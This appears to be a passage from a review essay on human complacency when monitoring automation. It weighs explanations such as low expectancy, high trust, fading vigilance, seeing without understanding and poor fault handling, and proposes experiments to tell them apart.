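Neville Moray, who had worked with Lee on trust in the faulty pump, objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Someone with several things to watch has to divide their time, and should spend little of it on a source that almost never goes wrong. They will sometimes miss a failure even if they divide their attention perfectly, so a miss does not show that they checked too little. To show that, researchers have to work out how often the person should have checked.

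In the gauge-monitoring task of the 1990s, a fault stayed visible for ten seconds, so a person had to look at least every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, to be sure of catching every one. The more reliable automation missed 12 malfunctions an hour, so each catch took 30 looks. If it had missed one malfunction every 1,000 hours, each catch would have taken 360,000 looks. Few people with other work to do would think that worthwhile for a gauge fault that corrects itself.

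Looking half as often also halves the number of failures caught, so the number caught per look stays the same. If every look takes the same effort, the best policy is to look every ten seconds when catching failures is worth that effort, and otherwise not to look at all. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight task with one automated part. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, perhaps partly for this reason.

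When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others, which looks like complacency. But their efficiency rose over time, whereas growing complacency should have lowered it. Perhaps they began with a poor strategy and were slowly improving it.

The grounding of the Royal Majesty shows that Moray's argument does not excuse every miss. Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C every half-hour for three and a half years would have taken about 61,000 checks. The grounding cost about $7 million, so each check would have been worth about $114. That figure is too high because it leaves out the ships whose antenna cables stayed in place. If only one ship in 50 had such a fault, a check would be worth about $2. But the position error built up over more than a day, so a check every four hours would have been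 enough, which raises the value of each to about $18. That is a good return on a minute or two of an officer's time, even before counting the danger to the 1,509 people aboard.

The difference lies mainly in how long the failure is visible before it does harm. Occasional checks can catch a slow drift, so an operator who never makes them has little excuse. Catching a fault that lasts ten seconds, or an obstacle that a car will reach in three, requires nearly continuous watching, which people are bad at.

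### Fading attention

In Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, people doing the simple visual task did worse late in the session. Trust in automation does not easily explain this.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* suggests that some of these people were thinking about something else. The studies it reviews estimate that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time on unrelated thoughts. In one of them, by Casner and Schooler, pilots flew airline-style approaches in a simulator. Higher levels of automation left them with little to do, and their minds wandered more when they were not interacting with the system. They tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

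The review also describes an analysis of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Among incidents in which investigators suspected that the crew had relied too much on automation, 77% involved a probable lapse of vigilance. Pilots might let their minds wander because they trust the automation, so not all of these incidents count as evidence against the trust account. Mind-wandering might also make pilots less careful about the automation, and the review does not establish which way the effect runs.

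### Looking without understanding

In N-SEEV, an event counts as noticed once the eye lands on it, but in several experiments people looked at the evidence and still did not act on it. In one Berlin experiment, most of the participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed. On the Volvo test track, the drivers who crashed were looking at the object in the last seconds before the crash.

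Earlier experiments had put the automated task in a separate window, so people might have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. In 1997, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this explanation by laying the automated display over the manual task. People still monitored the automation poorly, apparently because their attention was on the manual task.

This is strong evidence against the idea that misses depend only on which window people look at. It is weaker evidence that people looked directly at a failed gauge and did not see it, because someone can follow a cursor without looking at a pointer a few centimetres away. Overlapping displays are also cluttered, which makes any change harder to notice.

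Even when drivers look in the right place, their expectations may affect how they interpret what they see. Suppose a driver sees something odd ahead that is ten times as likely to appear when the car is about to fail as when it is not. If the driver had put the chance of a failure at 1%, they should now put it at about 9%. If they had put it at 2%, they should now put it at about 17%. In both cases they should still think the car is probably not about to fail, so they may wait for more evidence.

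### Not knowing what to do

An operator who notices the failure may still handle it badly. Slides from a National Academies workshop make a related point with a well-known model of situation awareness, which separates perceiving what is happening from understanding it and predicting what comes next. With more automation, people look less at the process it supports, so they perceive less of it. They may also understand it less, and looking more often would not necessarily restore that understanding.

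*The Effects of Automation-Induced Complacency on Fault Diagnosis and Management Performance* tested whether greater attentiveness would help. Participants learned to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and helped to manage them. Some received instructions meant to make them more engaged and accountable. After several routine faults, the aid failed at the same time as another fault occurred. Participants diagnosed and managed faults significantly worse at this first failure, and there were few differences between the more and less attentive groups.

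If the main problem had been too little effort, the instructions should have made more difference. The result fits better with a loss of practice or understanding, though the instructions may not have changed how closely people attended.

Lack of skill can't fully explain missed first failures either. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

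### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out simple versions of the five explanations. Each could be stretched to cover more results, at the cost of predicting less.

| Explanation | Eye movements before a miss | Telling people when failure is likely | Kind of failure | Benefit of an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low expectancy | Few looks at the place where the failure appears | Helps | Experience helps mainly with the same kind | Fades slowly as successes accumulate |
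| High trust | Few looks at anything the automation handles | Helps if it lowers trust | Experience of one kind helps with others | Fades as trust recovers |
| Declining vigilance | Looks may continue but become less effective | Little lasting effect | Faint signals suffer most | Brief, unless the person rests |
| Seeing without understanding | Normal looks at the evidence | Helps if people know what to look for | Worst when the evidence needs interpreting | Lasts if they learn what the evidence means |
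| Not knowing how to respond | Normal looks, then a late or wrong response | Little effect | Affects announced failures too | Lasts as long as the skill |

Eye movements support different explanations in different tasks. The controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less, as both expectancy and trust would predict. The test-track drivers and many of the Berlin participants looked at the evidence, which neither account can explain unless it also covers how people interpret what they see.

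In the 2019 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, people looked about equally at displays of very different reliability. This is a problem for the expectancy account in particular, unless participants were too busy to learn which displays were more reliable. They caught fewer failures when the workload was high, but every explanation in the table could account for that.

The effects of instructions favour expectancy over a general lack of effort as an explanation for the missed first failure. Telling people when to expect low reliability helped them in the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, while instructions to be attentive made little difference in the process-control experiment. But Bowden and colleagues' instructions also changed trust, so the result fits the trust account nearly as well. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions cannot prevent people from following an aid's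 wrong advice. This is compatible with Bowden and colleagues' result, because following wrong advice is a different error from overlooking a conflict.

Trust is a weaker explanation when the kind of failure changes. Practice with silent failures helped people in Berlin catch more silent failures but did not protect them from a wrong diagnosis, whereas a general loss of trust should have helped with both. Jackson and others' results on compliance and reliance support the same conclusion, since people adjusted to the particular error the aid made. Trust could still explain these results if people trust each function separately, which is reasonable, but trusting one function to work at one moment is very nearly the same as expecting it to work.

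People also catch false alarms about twice as often as misses. Salience may explain this better than trust or expectancy, since a false alarm puts something new on the screen.

Predictions about recovery are the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. In Lee and Moray's equation, about three-quarters of the trust lost to a brief fault returns after one good trial. The counting learner, whose estimated failure frequency rose from 1% to 2% after one failure, needs another 99 successes to get back to 1%. Checking should therefore fall back quickly if it follows trust, but stay raised for a long time if it follows estimated frequency. In the Berlin simulator, checking stayed high while trust recovered, which fits the learner. In the driving experiment, people returned to their videos while their trust was still low, which fits neither explanation. Checking probably also depends on what else people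 want to do, as Moray's argument implies.

### Telling the explanations apart

Trust and expectancy are difficult to separate because most things that change one also change the other. An experimenter could separate them by giving groups different instructions. One group would hear that the experimenters will switch off part of the automation at some point in the next ten minutes, as a drill, which would give them a reason to expect a failure but not to distrust the automation. A second group would hear that the automation had done poorly in tests of a function they will not use until later, which would give them a reason to distrust it but not to expect a failure now. A third group would hear neither.

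All three groups would then face the same silent failure within the ten minutes. If expectancy matters more, the drill group should look at the right place more often and miss fewer failures. If trust matters more, the group that heard about the poor tests should do better. The experimenter would need to ask participants about both trust and expectations before the failure, since they may not take the instructions as intended. Asking could itself make them suspicious, so it would be worth skipping the questions for half of each group.

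Expectancy and declining vigilance both predict more misses late in a session, because a long session usually also means a long run without failures. A ten-minute break away from the screen would help separate the two explanations, since it should restore some vigilance without changing how many times the automation has worked. If people who have just had a break catch many more failures than people who have not, declining vigilance probably explains part of the increase in misses. The break would have to be dull and free of any talk about the task, or people might use it to work out what the experiment was for.

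Researchers could test whether people looked at the failed display without understanding it by stopping the session shortly after the eye tracker records a look and asking what the display showed. Unlike the questions in the Berlin experiment, this one would come before the person had made a decision that could affect their memory. Each person could take part only once, because the question would reveal what the study is testing.

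A separate button for reporting anything odd would help distinguish poor understanding from trouble with the response. People who press it promptly but then correct the fault slowly or wrongly have noticed the failure and need practice in handling it, while those who never press it need a different kind of help. Participants given the button would also know that something odd might happen, so they would probably miss fewer failures than people do at work.
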